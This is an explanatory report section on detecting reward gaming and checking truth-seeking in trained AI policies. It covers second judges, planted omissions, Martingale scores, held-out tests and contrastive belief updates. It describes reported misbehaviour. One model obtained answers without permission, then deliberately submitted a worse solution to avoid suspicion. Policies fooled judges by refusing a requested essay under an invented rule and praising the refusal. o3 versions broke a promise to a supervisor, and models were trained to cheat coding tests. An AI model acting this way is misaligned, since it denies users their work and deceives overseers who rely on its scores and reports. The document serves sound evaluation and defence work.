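Small changes in accuracy are hard to detect. At 70% accuracy, a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. Accuracy can also hold steady while calibration gets worse, as Bereket and Leskovec found. A developer who rewards stated probabilities should therefore plot the Brier score and calibration error as well as accuracy.

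The answers have to stay hidden from the model, which is hard to ensure. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. This would look like honest progress on a plot of reward against accuracy.

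This check covers only questions with answer keys. A policy could stay accurate in mathematics, where the judge catches most errors, and still learn to give confident but unsupported answers about history.

### A different judge

If there is no answer key, the developer can have a second judge score the same answers. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

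Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied how well this works. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Liu and colleagues then trained policies using the small judges' scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' outputs.

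| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (1 is perfect) | What gpt-oss-120b made of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each question | 0.90 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | Scores kept rising |

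In the first three rows, the training judge's scores rose to or near the maximum while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, so scoring with a different judge revealed the gaming. Agreement on ordinary answers would not have predicted this, since the policies exploited even the judge with the highest agreement. A larger judge that didn't reason only delayed the fall in gpt-oss-120b's scores.

The policies in the last row got excellent scores from both judges by using a trick that fooled them. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule against exactly what the user had asked for. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave this 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy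 throughout the 100 outputs they read. They rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick, but it still worked.

It also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. In the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another policy trained on pairwise comparisons scored 86.2% there with similar tricks. Policies built on two other base models didn't match the first one's results on this benchmark, so such tricks don't always transfer.

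Two AI judges may agree because they share a weakness. The small judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may have picked up its blind spots, which would explain why a policy that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. A second judge from a different developer, trained on different data, is a better choice, though it could share the weakness too. Ye and colleagues applied a similar idea to evidence in their reader test, giving the same search results to several models.

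The developer should also read some of the answers. Anyone who read a few of these would have noticed that there was no essay. Finding subtler errors takes more time and requires access to the sources, as the experiment with the three-minute limit showed.

### Planted omissions, null effects and failures

A second judge can easily miss what an answer leaves out. To count omissions, the developer has to know what information there was to find, and the simplest way to know is to plant that information.

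A developer can plant a decisive fact in one document in the archive that an agent searches. The developer then checks the agent's log to see whether it opened the document, and its answer to see whether it reported the fact. If the agent opens the document in 70 of 100 trials and reports the fact in 42 of those 70, its finding rate is 70% and its reporting rate is 60%. A low finding rate suggests poor searching, and a low reporting rate suggests selective reporting.

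The developer can plant a null effect by shuffling one column of a dataset, which removes any real relationship with the other columns, and then check whether the agent still reports a relationship. The developer can also plant a failure by assigning a task that needs a missing file, and then check whether the agent admits that it couldn't finish.

An agent may game the reward by reporting no effect without looking properly, or by admitting failure on every task. A developer can catch this by including real effects and tasks that the agent can complete, and by counting false alarms as well as misses. Even if an agent admits all 100 planted failures, its true rate of hiding them could still be as high as 3%.

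Published experiments cover parts of this check. Bottman and Oblomkov planted bugs in programs. In a task from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or admit that it can't finish the work. Another task pressures the model to falsify a regulatory report.

Planted cases reveal only the kinds of omission that the developer thought of. They can also look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may report more carefully than usual. Developers can make recognition less likely by hiding the cases among ordinary work and changing them often.

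### Predictable changes of mind

The next check needs no answer key, because it measures how beliefs change during reasoning. If a forecaster says 60% but expects further thought to bring it to 70% on average, it should say 70% now. A rational reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might end up with, as in the earlier example of a search that moves a belief from 50% to 80% or 20% with equal chance. This is called the martingale property. Individual changes can be large, but nobody should be able to predict their direction from the starting belief alone.

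He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measurement. For each question they recorded a starting belief and the change that followed, then fitted a straight line:

change = *M* × starting belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale score. Its numerator is the sum, across questions, of the starting belief's difference from the average starting belief multiplied by the change's difference from the average change. Its denominator is the sum of the squared differences from the average starting belief. The table shows two invented models on the same four questions.

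| Starting belief | Model A ends at | Change | Model B ends at | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting belief is 0.5 and the average change is 0 for both models. For model A, the products add up to 0.04 and the squared distances to 0.20, so *M* is 0.2. Each of model A's beliefs moves further in the direction it already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For model B, the products cancel and *M* is 0. Model B's beliefs change more, but their starting values don't predict the direction of the change.

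He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. They told the models to defend their first view, to question it, or neither. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. Telling the models to question their first view hardly helped, as the overall average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no instruction.

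Forecasts were less accurate when the score was further from zero. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On the fitted line, forecasts did slightly better than that at a score of 0 and worse at a score of 0.04. This compares combinations of models and instructions, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. He et al. also acknowledge that they did not show the link for decisions on whether to accept papers, perhaps because those decisions are themselves noisy.

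The score also depends on who estimates the beliefs. He and colleagues had GPT-4o assign a probability after each step and asked it for its own estimate as an independent observer, so the result partly measures how the reasoning would sway a reader. Other AI judges and two human raters gave broadly similar estimates, although the humans checked only about 20 problems each.

A positive score can also occur because a model's first answers are too cautious, in which case careful reasoning should move them away from 50%. Errors in measuring the starting belief lower the score and can hide entrenchment. A model that never changes its beliefs scores exactly zero, as does one that adds ten points to every belief, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the reasoning is good. The developer should therefore also check the size and average direction of the changes, and compare the score before and after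 training.

### Transfer to other measures

A policy may improve only on the measure it was trained on. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested this with measures for the seven failures of truth-seeking it describes.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Verdict of an AI judge that uses debate |
| Putting acceptability before evidence | The same kind of judge |
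| Parroting common wisdom | The same kind of judge |
| Confirmation bias | Predictability of belief changes, as in the Martingale score |
| Latent sycophancy (the user's opinion distorts the reasoning) | Loss of accuracy when the user backs a false but easily defended answer |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's answers to other questions |
| Claims too vague to test | How much an answer helps another model predict facts from outside sources (this measure failed) |

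The six working measures have only initial support. After calibration on three examples marked by people, the debate-based judge's scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings, but the researchers don't know whether that correlation would hold if a model were trained to raise those scores. They validated the consistency measure partly by its strong correlation with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Votes are a form of approval, so agreeing with them is weak evidence that a measure tracks truth.

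The researchers trained on one measure and tested on others. In about half of the tests outside the training conditions, the training did not help or did harm. Only two pairs of measures showed substantial transfer, both within a single subject. On conceptual questions, training for consistency made answers less confused, and on forecasting questions, training for accuracy made answers more consistent. Across different system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), the researchers found no correlation between accuracy at forecasting and accuracy at reviewing papers.

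About half is roughly what chance would produce if training on one measure had no effect on the others, since noise would make some results look better and others worse. The coverage reward seems to be an exception, because the post reports that training on it led to large gains on other measures and subjects. The post doesn't explain how this fits with the generally weak transfer. The researchers describe the study as preparation for later work and warn against treating it as conclusive.

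If truth-seeking were a single trait, training that improved one good measure of it should usually improve the rest. Noisy measures could hide some of this transfer, since two measures that each correlate at 0.6 with the trait would correlate at only about 0.36 with each other. But until someone finds stronger transfer, a single "truth-seeking" score will depend heavily on which measures it includes and their weights. It can also hide harm, because if training raises one of six measures by 30 points and lowers the other five by 4 points each, the average still rises by 1.7. The developer should report each measure separately, on subjects that the policy didn't train on.

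### Whether the model pursues the reward itself

A policy could do well on all these checks because it has learned to predict what graders want. Its behaviour might then change if the context suggested that nobody was grading it, or that the grader wanted something else.

In July 2026 researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which tests for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. If both copies tend to write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers teach the preferences through training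 instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The model's tendency to follow the grader grew over the run, while its preferences between the other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. The supervisor task showed the same trend. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

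The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For a second model, the shift was much smaller, rising from 2 points to 15.

This check takes the most work of the six, because the developer has to retrain copies of the model and confirm that the copies absorbed the documents. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may not be pursuing reward, or the copies may not have adopted the new beliefs. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tests were short programming tasks.

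### Keeping some tests out of training

Training on a test for gaming can make it useless as a test. Suppose half of all training runs produce a policy that games its reward, and a test passes 90% of sound policies and 30% of gaming ones. A policy that passes then has a 75% chance of being sound. This still holds if the developer discards every policy that fails and starts a new, independent run each time. But if the test becomes part of the reward, gaming policies may learn to pass it. Once 90% of them do, a policy that passes has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as before it was tested.

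A policy rewarded for a Martingale score near zero could game the reward by no longer revising its probability estimates. He et al. suggest trying the score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score also improves. This check works only if the Brier score is not part of the reward.

Information about a test also leaks into training indirectly. A developer who changes the reward after each failed test, or picks the best of 50 saved versions of a model by test score, is selecting for policies that pass. Testing on new questions removes the effect of luck on particular questions, but it doesn't fix a weakness in the measure itself.

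Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, formalize this. They describe what a developer wants as a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure, set of situations and acceptable level of error. The developer trains the model on some requirements, freezes it, and then tests it on new ones. The penalty for each requirement is the square of any error above the acceptable level, or zero if the model meets the requirement. The *mis-alignment gap* is the average penalty over all requirements minus the average over those used in training.

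For example, a policy might meet every training requirement, so its average training penalty is 0. On four new requirements, it might meet two and exceed the permitted error on the others by 0.2 and 0.4. Its average penalty on these is (0.2² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.05, which is also the estimated gap. A small gap is reassuring only if the training penalty is also small, because a policy that fails equally badly on both sets of requirements has a small gap too.

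The guarantees require far more tests than anyone has for truth-seeking. To estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the simplest method in the paper uses 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the Anthropic fellowship study had only six working measures. The new requirements must also be sampled at random from everything the developer cares about, and nobody has a list of those things.

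A developer can still apply the principle on a small scale by dividing the tests into three groups before training starts. The first group supplies rewards. The developer uses the second to compare reward designs, so it gradually becomes less independent. The developer holds back the third until it has chosen a final model. Ideally, people outside the training team write and run these held-back tests. They should be a different kind of test from those that supply rewards, because a policy that fools one AI judge may fool another. For instance, if an AI judge supplied the reward, the held-back tests could include planted omissions and new questions with known answers.

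The drawback is that the developer can't use a reserve test to improve the model. If the final model fails a reserve test and the developer changes the reward in response, that test moves to the second group, and the developer needs a new reserve test before testing again.
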